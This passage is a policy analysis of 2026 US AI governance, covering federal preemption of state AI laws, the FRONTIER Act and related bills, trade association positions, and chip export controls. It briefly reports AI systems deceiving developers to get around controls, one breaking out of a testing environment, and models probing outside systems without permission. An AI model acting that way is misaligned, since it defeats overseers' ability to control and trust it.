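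The defeat changed what supporters of preemption asked for. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), the debate produced a consensus that Congress should not override state laws without also creating a national framework. This was easy to agree on because it left open what the framework would contain.

### What the executive order could do without Congress

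In November 2025 President Trump called for one federal standard, and House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but the final text did not include it. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states, attach conditions to grants where Congress has allowed it, and use their existing regulatory powers.

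| Body | Task under the order | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force to sue states over AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | Not published by 22 June |
| Commerce Department | Deny those states broadband money not needed for building networks | 11 March | No notice by 22 June |
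| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when its ban on deception overrides state AI laws | 11 March | Draft on 1 July, still a proposal in late November |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | Still waiting for the list on 22 June |
| White House advisers | Recommend legislation | None | Framework on 20 March |

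Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, which is also the source for the dates up to June. The Commerce Department's delay matters most for frontier safety. The department's list of state laws must include those that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and a hostile reader could put California's SB 53 in that category. The FCC's reporting standard is also meant to override conflicting state laws, so it could affect state deadlines for reporting incidents.

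California had the most at stake because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). MultiState reported that the threat to broadband money led legislators in Virginia to hold back on AI bills in 2026. But the number of bills nationwide kept rising, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them not to do.

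The associations welcomed Trump's order but did not treat it as a substitute for a statute. BSA was pleased that it called for a legislative proposal and said legislation was the best way to remove barriers to AI. NetChoice (2026) praised the order when he signed it, but by July it was telling the FTC that the law against deception has no clause overriding state law. NetChoice also said that courts would not defer to the agency's view and that a company relying on the FTC's statement would have no viable defence against a state.

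NetChoice also thought the draft could make safety work legally riskier. The FTC proposed to treat some undisclosed design choices that affect a model's accuracy as deceptive. NetChoice pointed out that training a model to refuse dangerous requests is such a choice, and asked for a safe harbour for good-faith safeguards. The draft, which was meant to remove state rules, could therefore have exposed developers to federal penalties for the kind of precautions that safety bills encourage.

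In the same comments, NetChoice asked the FTC to write a report for Congress identifying conflicting state mandates and documenting what they cost developers. Such a report would provide evidence missing from the associations' case, because their letters to Congress, like NetChoice's letter to Lamont, contain no example of two laws that conflict.

### What the courts have decided

The Justice Department's task force made its first intervention in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI, a NetChoice member, sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's AI Act. The department joined the case two weeks later. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes a department official who accused the state of forcing "woke DEI ideology" into AI products. As NetChoice noted, the department relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments and did not argue that existing federal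 law overrides Colorado's. The case therefore did little to test the legal theory in the FTC's draft.

The Washington Legal Foundation counts Colorado as the task force's first win because a court blocked enforcement within days. But Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the state had already agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered the company's request. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled on the suits. The lawsuits may have sped up the legislature, but the state was already considering revisions in 2025.

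xAI has had less success in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that create fake nude images of people. The Justice Department supported the company there too, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

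Neither case concerned a frontier safety law. Litigation is also slow, because each suit can challenge only one state's law and the government must show that the law is unlawful. An association that wants to override the laws in California, New York and Illinois all at once still needs Congress.

### The January letter and the White House framework

On 28 January 2026 a coalition of 43 organisations sent Congress a letter asking it to temporarily override "certain state laws" on AI. The first signatory is Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group. Only four of the others are trade associations: CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association, NetChoice and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers. Most of the rest are campaign groups and think tanks that favour free markets, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the R Street Institute and state groups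 such as the Goldwater Institute in Arizona.

TechNet, ITI, BSA and the U.S. Chamber did not sign the letter, so it is better evidence of support among free-market groups than of a consensus among AI companies.

The signatories were more cautious than supporters of the moratorium had been in 2025. They asked for a temporary override, without saying how long it should last, and stressed that existing laws would still apply. But they wanted Congress to override state laws before writing the national framework. If Congress then failed to agree on one, frontier developers would have no AI-specific safety duties while the override lasted.

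BSA had made a different proposal a week earlier. "Preempt With Precision" (BSA, 2026) would tie preemption to the specific issues on which Congress sets a national approach. Under this proposal, a federal law on frontier transparency might replace SB 53 but leave a state's rules on hiring software alone. This answers the attorneys general's objection better than a moratorium does, because states would lose authority only where Congress had acted.

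The White House published its recommendations to Congress on 20 March. They would let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, their zoning powers over data centres, and control over their own use of AI. But states could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer when someone else uses its model illegally. Just Security, a law and policy journal, concludes that state laws requiring frontier developers to report on safety are the main ones the White House wants to override.

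The framework offers little in their place. It recommends that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for the risks, in consultation with developers. It does not propose that developers test their models, submit to audits or report incidents, and it opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI. The White House would supply the national framework that the consensus after the moratorium required, but it would have no equivalent of the main duties in the frontier laws.

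Five associations responded to the White House's AI framework the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) applauded the prospect of a single framework that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. NetChoice's *White House Releases AI Framework to Govern Tech for Americans Nationwide* was also positive, but warned that the proposals for checking users' ages could restrict protected speech. TechNet wanted the framework to focus on high-risk uses and national security, with standards from NIST.

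BSA's *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026) welcomed the recommendations but repeated its call for precision and for "appropriate state-level flexibility". CCIA (2026) did not mention preemption and warned that an overly restrictive approach might "invite legal challenge". None of the five asked Congress to replace the reporting duties that developers would no longer have. However, these were short press statements, and the associations have discussed federal duties elsewhere.

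By late November 2026, the associations faced a less favourable Congress. Democrats will control the House from January, and Broadband Breakfast reported that Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the leading House bill, wants floor preemption, which would set a federal minimum and let states go further. Companies could then have to follow both a national rule and California's.

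## Which federal safety requirements would they accept?

The associations spent more than a year asking Congress for a national standard without saying much about what it should require of developers. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave them a detailed proposal to respond to when they published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year bar on state laws about developing AI models.

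### The Great American AI Act

Many of the draft's duties resemble those in California's SB 53. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Those with more than $50 million would have had to report serious incidents and publish a short report with each new model.

*The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), from the office of Lori Trahan, defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same three kinds of danger and the same thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. It counts help with weapons only if that help is not publicly available. It also uses the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", which NetChoice had criticised as too vague in Connecticut's bill a month earlier.

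The draft was tougher than SB 53 in several ways. Developers would have had to report any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. The draft would have protected contractors as well as employees from losing their jobs for reporting violations, and workers punished for reporting could have claimed reinstatement and double back pay. The maximum penalty was $1 million for each day of a violation, so a large developer that went a year without publishing a framework could have owed $365 million.

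The biggest addition was an audit by "independent verification organizations". *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office, explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would have licensed them to check whether a large developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Under SB 53, a company can comply by following a weak framework. Developers would have hired their own verifiers, which would have given them a reason to be lenient, but CAISI would have had to revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence or passed models that turned out to be too risky.

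In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models specifically, but they could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI, and general laws would have stayed in force. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have displaced the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, along with a California law that makes developers summarise their training data.

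The safety framework and incident reporting duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Since the first frameworks were due a year after enactment, large developers might have had to follow them for only two years.

ITI's chief executive praised the draft, and TechNet later called it "a constructive starting point". But ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought it unlikely to pass, partly because some in the industry opposed it.

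Safety groups mostly objected to the bar on state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project went further in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, saying the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". That overstates the case, because the draft left most such laws alone and required audits that only Illinois had approved. But a state rule on how companies train chatbots for children might well have counted as regulating development.

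### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, the bill would set a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

The bill requires more of developers that earn and spend more. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report incidents and publish a report with each new model. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over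 the same period, must also let a licensed verifier assess them continuously.

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If training gets cheaper, a developer could build a dangerous model without spending enough to need an audit.

*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), also from Trahan's office, describes two new government powers. The first is to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which California cannot do under SB 53. The second is an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew a final order. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then challenge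 it in court.

These limits make the power narrower than SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, which had no time limit. The bill would also stop any other federal body from restricting a model on the same grounds, so a developer would know which official it had to satisfy.

Licensed verifiers would use a less demanding test to assess a company's precautions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes precautions acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with large expected medical or economic benefits could pass and still be quite dangerous, and the developer will usually know more about those benefits than the verifier does.

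Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the draft. Reportable incidents now include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

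The bill would also require large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another agreed schedule. CCIA and TechNet had objected to a nearly identical requirement in SB 53.

The new bill dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, probably because it kept only the parts that concerned the Commerce Department. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. The bill would let any member of the public, presumably including employees, confidentially report a safety incident, but it would give no remedy to an employee who lost their job for doing so.

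The bar on state laws became much narrower. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the broader version, according to Lori Trahan's office. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute liked the bill but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying*, also from Trahan's office.

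Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill, including the Institute for Law & AI, whose Charlie Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". None of the nine was a trade association for AI companies. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, said in a separate statement that the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. She welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" but did not say whether TechNet supported the bill.

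### Trahan's floor version

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the state-law clause to floor preemption. Under it, states could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November.

The change would matter most to states that want to go beyond the federal rules, for example with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. States could also restore some requirements that industry lobbying removed, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models.

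Three other House members published an outline for a rival AI safety bill on the same day as Trahan's proposal. Sara Jacobs's office announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

### The Senate's talks and the safety groups' demands

Senate negotiators were considering stronger measures. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report on talks between Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

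| Provision | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Outside review | Licensed verifier checks compliance and adequacy | Yearly compliance audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | In dispute |
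| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Unknown |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Government power to block a model | No | Temporary emergency orders | Yes |
| State laws displaced | Laws on model development, for three years | Rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | State AI laws, extent unknown |

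The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. One of Reuters' four sources was a lobbyist involved in the talks, so at least some outside interests knew the terms before the public did.

The combination of a duty of care and limits on release is close to what the associations fought in SB 1047. This time the senators were also offering to override state laws, so the associations' response to a published text is worth watching.

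Two other AI safety bills stalled in the Senate that month when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track them, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A single senator's objection is normally enough to block fast-tracking, so these defeats are weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone.

On 16 September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, among them Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sent senators their minimum demands for a federal law. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than by companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that left states free to go further. They described whistleblower protections as important but did not include them in the minimum.

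The FRONTIER Act came fairly close to meeting the first two demands, because it required audits and let the Commerce Department set minimum rules for safety frameworks. It did not meet the third until Trahan rewrote the state-law clause in November.

### The voluntary alternatives

While Congress debated, the White House relied on voluntary agreements. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), President Trump signed an order on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in early June, a day before OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework. The order asked some companies to give the government 30 days to review a frontier model before release, as Mitchell reported in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Companies could decline the reviews, and the order created no equivalent of the FRONTIER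 Act's emergency power.

The accord of 29 September covered more. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Nvidia. In the month before, several developers had disclosed that their models broke into or probed outside systems without permission. Lau and colleagues reported that the companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

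This resembles the audits in the FRONTIER Act, but a company that violates the Act could pay $1 million a day, whereas breaking a promise under the accord brings only embarrassment. The accord also leaves state laws unchanged, so it doesn't meet the associations' main request.

The accord makes it harder for the associations to claim that frontier developers cannot work with outside auditors. The leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have now agreed to such auditors, and all four companies have belonged to at least one of the associations discussed here. An association could still object to who licenses the auditors or what they may see. The U.S. Chamber, which favours existing laws and voluntary standards, can also point to the accord as proof that its approach produces commitments.

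### Where the six associations stand

The table below shows the associations' positions on the main federal provisions and, where useful, on similar state rules. "Silent" means that an association did not mention the subject in its statement on the FRONTIER Act. "Unclear" means that an association may have taken a position elsewhere, so it should not be counted as silent.

| Association | Outside audits | Incident reporting | Whistleblower protection | Power to block a model | Overriding state laws |
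|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | For |
| CCIA | Unclear | Wanted lighter rules in SB 53 | Objected to the rules in SB 53 and SB 5 | Unclear, but opposed SB 1047 | For, but unclear on a floor |
| TechNet | Silent | Silent, but wanted lighter rules in SB 53 | Silent, but objected to the rules in SB 53 | Silent, but opposed SB 1047 | Silent, but backed the 2025 moratorium |
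| BSA | Unclear, but supports companies' own impact assessments | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | For, on issues where Congress sets rules |
| NetChoice | Unclear | Unclear, but opposed the RAISE Act | Unclear, but opposed SB 5 | Unclear, but opposed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act | For, by statute |
| U.S. Chamber | Unclear, but prefers voluntary standards | Unclear, but prefers voluntary standards | Unclear | Unclear, but opposed SB 1047 | For |

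The objections in this table all concern state bills, and an association might accept a requirement from Congress that it opposed in a California bill. ITI's praise for the June draft is also hard to interpret, because the draft covered topics from audits to AI education, and ITI could welcome it as a whole without agreeing to every duty in it.

### Do they want the duties, or only preemption?

An association might back a federal safety bill because it thinks audits and incident reports are sensible, or because it would accept them in exchange for overriding state laws. Trahan's floor version helps distinguish these motives because it keeps the duties but removes much of what the associations would get in return. An association that still supported the bill would show that it valued the duties themselves.

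If an association turned against the version that sets a federal floor and lets states add to it, its opposition would be harder to interpret. A company can sincerely favour a federal audit and still not want a second, different audit in Illinois, so the association might be objecting to duplication.

The test has no direct result so far. On 29 November, ten days after the outline appeared, Broadband Breakfast's open questions still included whether CCIA would accept a federal floor and what the industry would trade for preemption. The associations have had little time to respond and have no full text to work from.

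Their earlier choices are more informative. The associations' support has followed preemption much more closely than safety requirements. None of the technology associations that took a position on California's SB 53, which offered disclosure duties without any preemption, supported it. CCIA, TechNet and NetChoice backed the moratorium that Congress considered in 2025, which included preemption but no safety duties. None of the five associations that responded to the White House's framework in March asked for the safety duties it left out.

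TechNet's response to the FRONTIER Act is some evidence that it cares about more than preemption. The bill would require more of developers than the June draft and give them less protection from the states, yet TechNet still welcomed it as a contribution to the debate. But an association risks very little by making a polite statement, especially when a bill has a long way to go, and TechNet promised only to keep talking to the sponsors.

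BSA fits the pattern least well. It recommended impact assessments before states had passed the laws it now wants Congress to override, and its preemption proposal is narrower than most. But impact assessments don't require an outside auditor, so BSA's record does not show that it would accept an audit of a frontier developer.

CCIA's economic case suggests that it wants broader preemption than either version of the FRONTIER Act offers. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including roughly $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and Broadband Breakfast notes that no independent body produced it. Even on those assumptions, the FRONTIER Act would probably deliver little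 of the money, because it leaves states free to regulate how the businesses adopting AI use it.

### After the midterms

The November elections weakened the associations' position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily in the choices of more than half of voters. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

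A strict federal law still faces obstacles. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and Trump could veto the result. Democrats also have not settled who will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that Schumer has not said where he stands.

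Democrats will also hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and full control of six more state governments. California had already set up a system in September to certify independent AI evaluators. Further state laws would make federal preemption more valuable to the associations, while Congress becomes less likely to grant it.

The associations can still refuse a federal floor and wait. Their members would avoid the FRONTIER Act's audits and emergency orders for now, but three state frontier laws would remain in force and any state legislature could pass another.

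## What have they argued about chip export controls?

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for AI chips. Since December 2024, trade associations have opposed or tried to narrow six proposals to tighten these controls. By early December 2026, three of the six were close to becoming law.

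### Why the government controls AI chips

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, many of them designed by Nvidia. A company that can't get enough of these chips can't train a frontier model, however good its researchers are. Governments can control the sale of advanced chips more easily than the spread of software or ideas, because chips are physical goods that can be counted and only a few companies make them.

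FDD Action (2026), a national security campaign group, writes in a coalition letter to Congress that the first Trump administration restricted the machines that make advanced chips, and the Biden administration extended the controls to the chips themselves. Perlo (2026) reports in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that Chinese AI companies have often named a lack of chips as their main obstacle, which suggests that the controls have worked to some extent.

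Safety advocates also have reason to care about export controls, because California can fine a developer that sells its models to Californians but has little power over a laboratory in China. While chips are scarce, few organisations can train the most dangerous models, and most of those that can are subject to American law. The safety group ARI has also campaigned for several of the chip bills. However, export controls only limit who can build a model and don't make any model safer.

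Chip companies depend on foreign customers for most of their sales. They put roughly a fifth of their revenue back into research, according to SIA's David Isaacs. In his Senate testimony, *Trade in Critical Supply Chains* (2025), he called the global market the "engine" that pays for new research and factories. But those foreign sales include every kind of chip sold to every country, and controls on advanced AI chips put only a small part of them at risk.

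### The AI diffusion rule

Controls on sales to China leave a gap, because a company in a third country can buy chips and pass them on to China. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, introduced on 15 January 2025, applied controls to most of the world. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a think tank paper critical of the rule, explains that the framework sorted countries into tiers and severely limited exports to most countries outside a small group of close allies. The rule was also meant to make American chip companies keep at least half of their AI chip production for domestic users.

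TechNet, CCIA, ITI, SIA and SIIA had objected in a joint letter to the White House on 20 December 2024, before the rule came out (SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024)). They predicted that countries facing caps would turn to Chinese suppliers "eager to fill the void". That prediction depended on China having chips to spare, which is doubtful if its own AI companies were short of them. Any shortage may not last, however, as ITI later cited a Financial Times report that China was trying to triple its output of AI chips.

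The associations' practical objections were stronger. To comply with a country's cap, a seller needs to know how many chips all other sellers, including foreign competitors, have sold there. The associations doubted that companies could collect this information or that BIS had the staff to run a worldwide licensing system. They also complained that officials planned to issue the rule without proper consultation and had classed it as "not economically significant", although the threshold for significance was $200 million and the AI industry was worth many times that.

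The joint letter does not mention smuggling, which was a large part of the case for controlling sales to third countries. Perlo reports that loopholes have let buyers in such countries acquire billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips that they could forward to China. In one March 2026 case, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. The associations asked the White House to work with industry on a better approach but did not propose one.

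In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it.

### The GAIN AI Act

The next proposal came from Congress. Under the Senate's version of the GAIN AI Act, a company that wanted to sell advanced chips to a "country of concern", such as China, would have had to certify that it had offered the same chips to Americans first. According to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), the company also could not sell if it had a backlog of American orders or could reasonably foresee that the sale would cause one in the next 12 months.

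SIA's president, Neuffer (2025), told congressional leaders on 5 September that it would be "virtually impossible" for any company to make this certification. He argued that an American could block a foreign sale indefinitely just by expressing interest in the chips, and that the months it normally takes to make a chip might count as a backlog. Companies would also have to publish confidential details about prices and customers.

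The first of these complaints is valid, because a competitor could express interest in chips it never meant to buy. A deadline for placing an order would have fixed much of the problem, but SIA asked Congress to drop the provision rather than amend it. The complaint about production times is weaker, at least against the later text that Brookings examined. That text counted a backlog only when a company could not deliver within "commercially standard" times. Brookings still found this wording too ambiguous, because regulators and companies could disagree about what was standard.

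Neuffer also claimed that the act would extend restrictions to more than 140 new countries and to chips for gaming consoles. Brookings counts about two dozen countries of concern. The figures may refer to different versions of the bill, or Neuffer may have been counting countries where sellers would need a licence but not the certification.

ITI (2025) followed three days later with a broader letter. It called the GAIN AI Act "overly broad" and said the act would strain BIS, which needed more money to enforce existing rules. ITI supported a proposed $122 million increase in the bureau's budget. In a footnote, it said the letter reflects members' collective opinions "and not the position of any one company". This matters because the act would have helped some ITI members at the expense of others, by giving AI developers and cloud companies priority over Chinese customers in buying chips from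 Nvidia and AMD.

Supporters replied that the shortage was real. MacKenzie notes in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked about 12 months ahead in late 2024, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said "everything's sold out". Executives at Amazon and Microsoft, which donate to Brookings, said in October 2025 that they were short of electrical power or space more than chips. Both accounts can be true, since a cloud company may order every chip it can get and then have to wait for the power or space to run them.

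Nvidia's full order book weakens SIA's claim that the act would "irreparably harm global demand", because a company that has sold everything it can make loses little revenue when the law changes who its customers are. But SIA was probably right about the certification, since a company with a year-long queue would have struggled to certify that it had no backlog. The act could therefore have worked as a ban on selling the best chips to China for as long as the shortage lasted, which many of its supporters would have welcomed.

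The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill, but the House did not, and negotiators left it out of the final law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lobbied against the act with the White House's backing.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A Chinese company can train a model without importing chips by renting computing time from a data centre in another country. The Remote Access Security Act would let the US government apply export controls to this kind of access.

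ITI did not reject the idea outright, but wrote in September 2025 that the bill could harm American companies' competitiveness and "at a minimum" needed refining to address specific concerns such as computing power and malicious cyber activity. It saw some improvements in a version by Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, but wanted the scope to be clearer still. This request was reasonable, because almost every online service gives somebody remote access to a computer, and a loosely worded law could require a licence for ordinary business software. A law limited to customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model would affect very few people.

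In June 2026, FDD Action and its co-signers asked Congress to restrict remote access by companies affiliated with China. They listed such access, along with smuggling, as a way for China to catch up. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access on 16 November, before Congress had acted. Two weeks later, Nvidia said that it was applying the department's new rules worldwide and supported efforts in Congress to make them law, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). A statute would last longer than a departmental rule, which a new administration can withdraw as easily as Trump's withdrew the diffusion rule.

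### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to catch chips that smugglers divert after a legal sale. It would require exporters to track where their advanced chips are and to tell the government if someone diverts or tampers with them.

ITI argued in 2025 that if Congress required location checks on chips, Chinese chipmakers would advertise their own products as "tracking-free". It wanted Congress to support a study of the checks instead, as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had proposed. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) opposed the Chip Security Act in early March 2026. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), Neuffer said that SIA's members could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", and that rushing to require them could undermine trust in American chips abroad.

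These are separate objections, and the first is easier to test. A server in a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot make the reply arrive sooner, so the method works as long as nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip.

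Nvidia already had a tool of this kind when SIA made its statement. It announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

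As drafted, the bill would allow data centre inspections or written assurances from companies as well as location signals from the chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Inspections and written assurances need no new technology, but a smuggler can lie in a written assurance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September 2026 that location signals would be the most cost-effective of the three.

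Six companies that track sensitive shipments wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 to support the bill. They said better checks would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets. They may well profit from a tracking requirement, so their sales forecast deserves as much suspicion as the chip industry's. Their experience is better evidence, but it is limited. One of the six, GeoComply, checks the location of customers for Amazon Prime Video, the gambling company FanDuel and the BBC. Stopping someone from watching a programme in the wrong country is much easier than stopping a well-funded smuggler who has physical control of the chip.

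The most direct challenge to SIA came from Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could meet the requirements, reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster wants the bill to pass and acknowledged that Nvidia "never put anything in writing", so his account would be weak evidence on its own.

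Nvidia's own conduct soon greatly weakened the claim that checking a chip's location may be infeasible. On 30 November the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc reports that the resulting records can be used in BIS audits, and the tool already covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. Nvidia had strong reason to avoid a costly promise it could not keep, so its announcement is much better evidence of feasibility than a private conversation or a letter from tracking companies.

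It is still unclear whether tracking can stop a determined smuggler. Nvidia's requirement covers one type of customer, and a thief could stop running the software. If a chip stopped reporting, though, investigators would at least know where to look. SIA could still argue that a legal mandate for all exporters differs from one company's voluntary programme, since smaller chip companies may not have a similar tool ready.

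Nvidia had earlier made a different argument, that smuggling was too small to matter. In October it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion of controlled products was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. The Justice Department's $2.5 billion case makes this hard to accept, and on 3 December Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

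The objection about trust is unresolved. A foreign government might reasonably dislike American chips that report their location, and it is plausible that some buyers would prefer Chinese ones, as ITI predicts. The tracking companies predict the opposite, because sellers could more safely supply countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia if they could prove that the chips stayed there. Nvidia's new requirement will partly test these predictions, and ITI's argument will look much stronger if Nvidia's cloud customers leave for Chinese suppliers.

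### The 2026 defence bill

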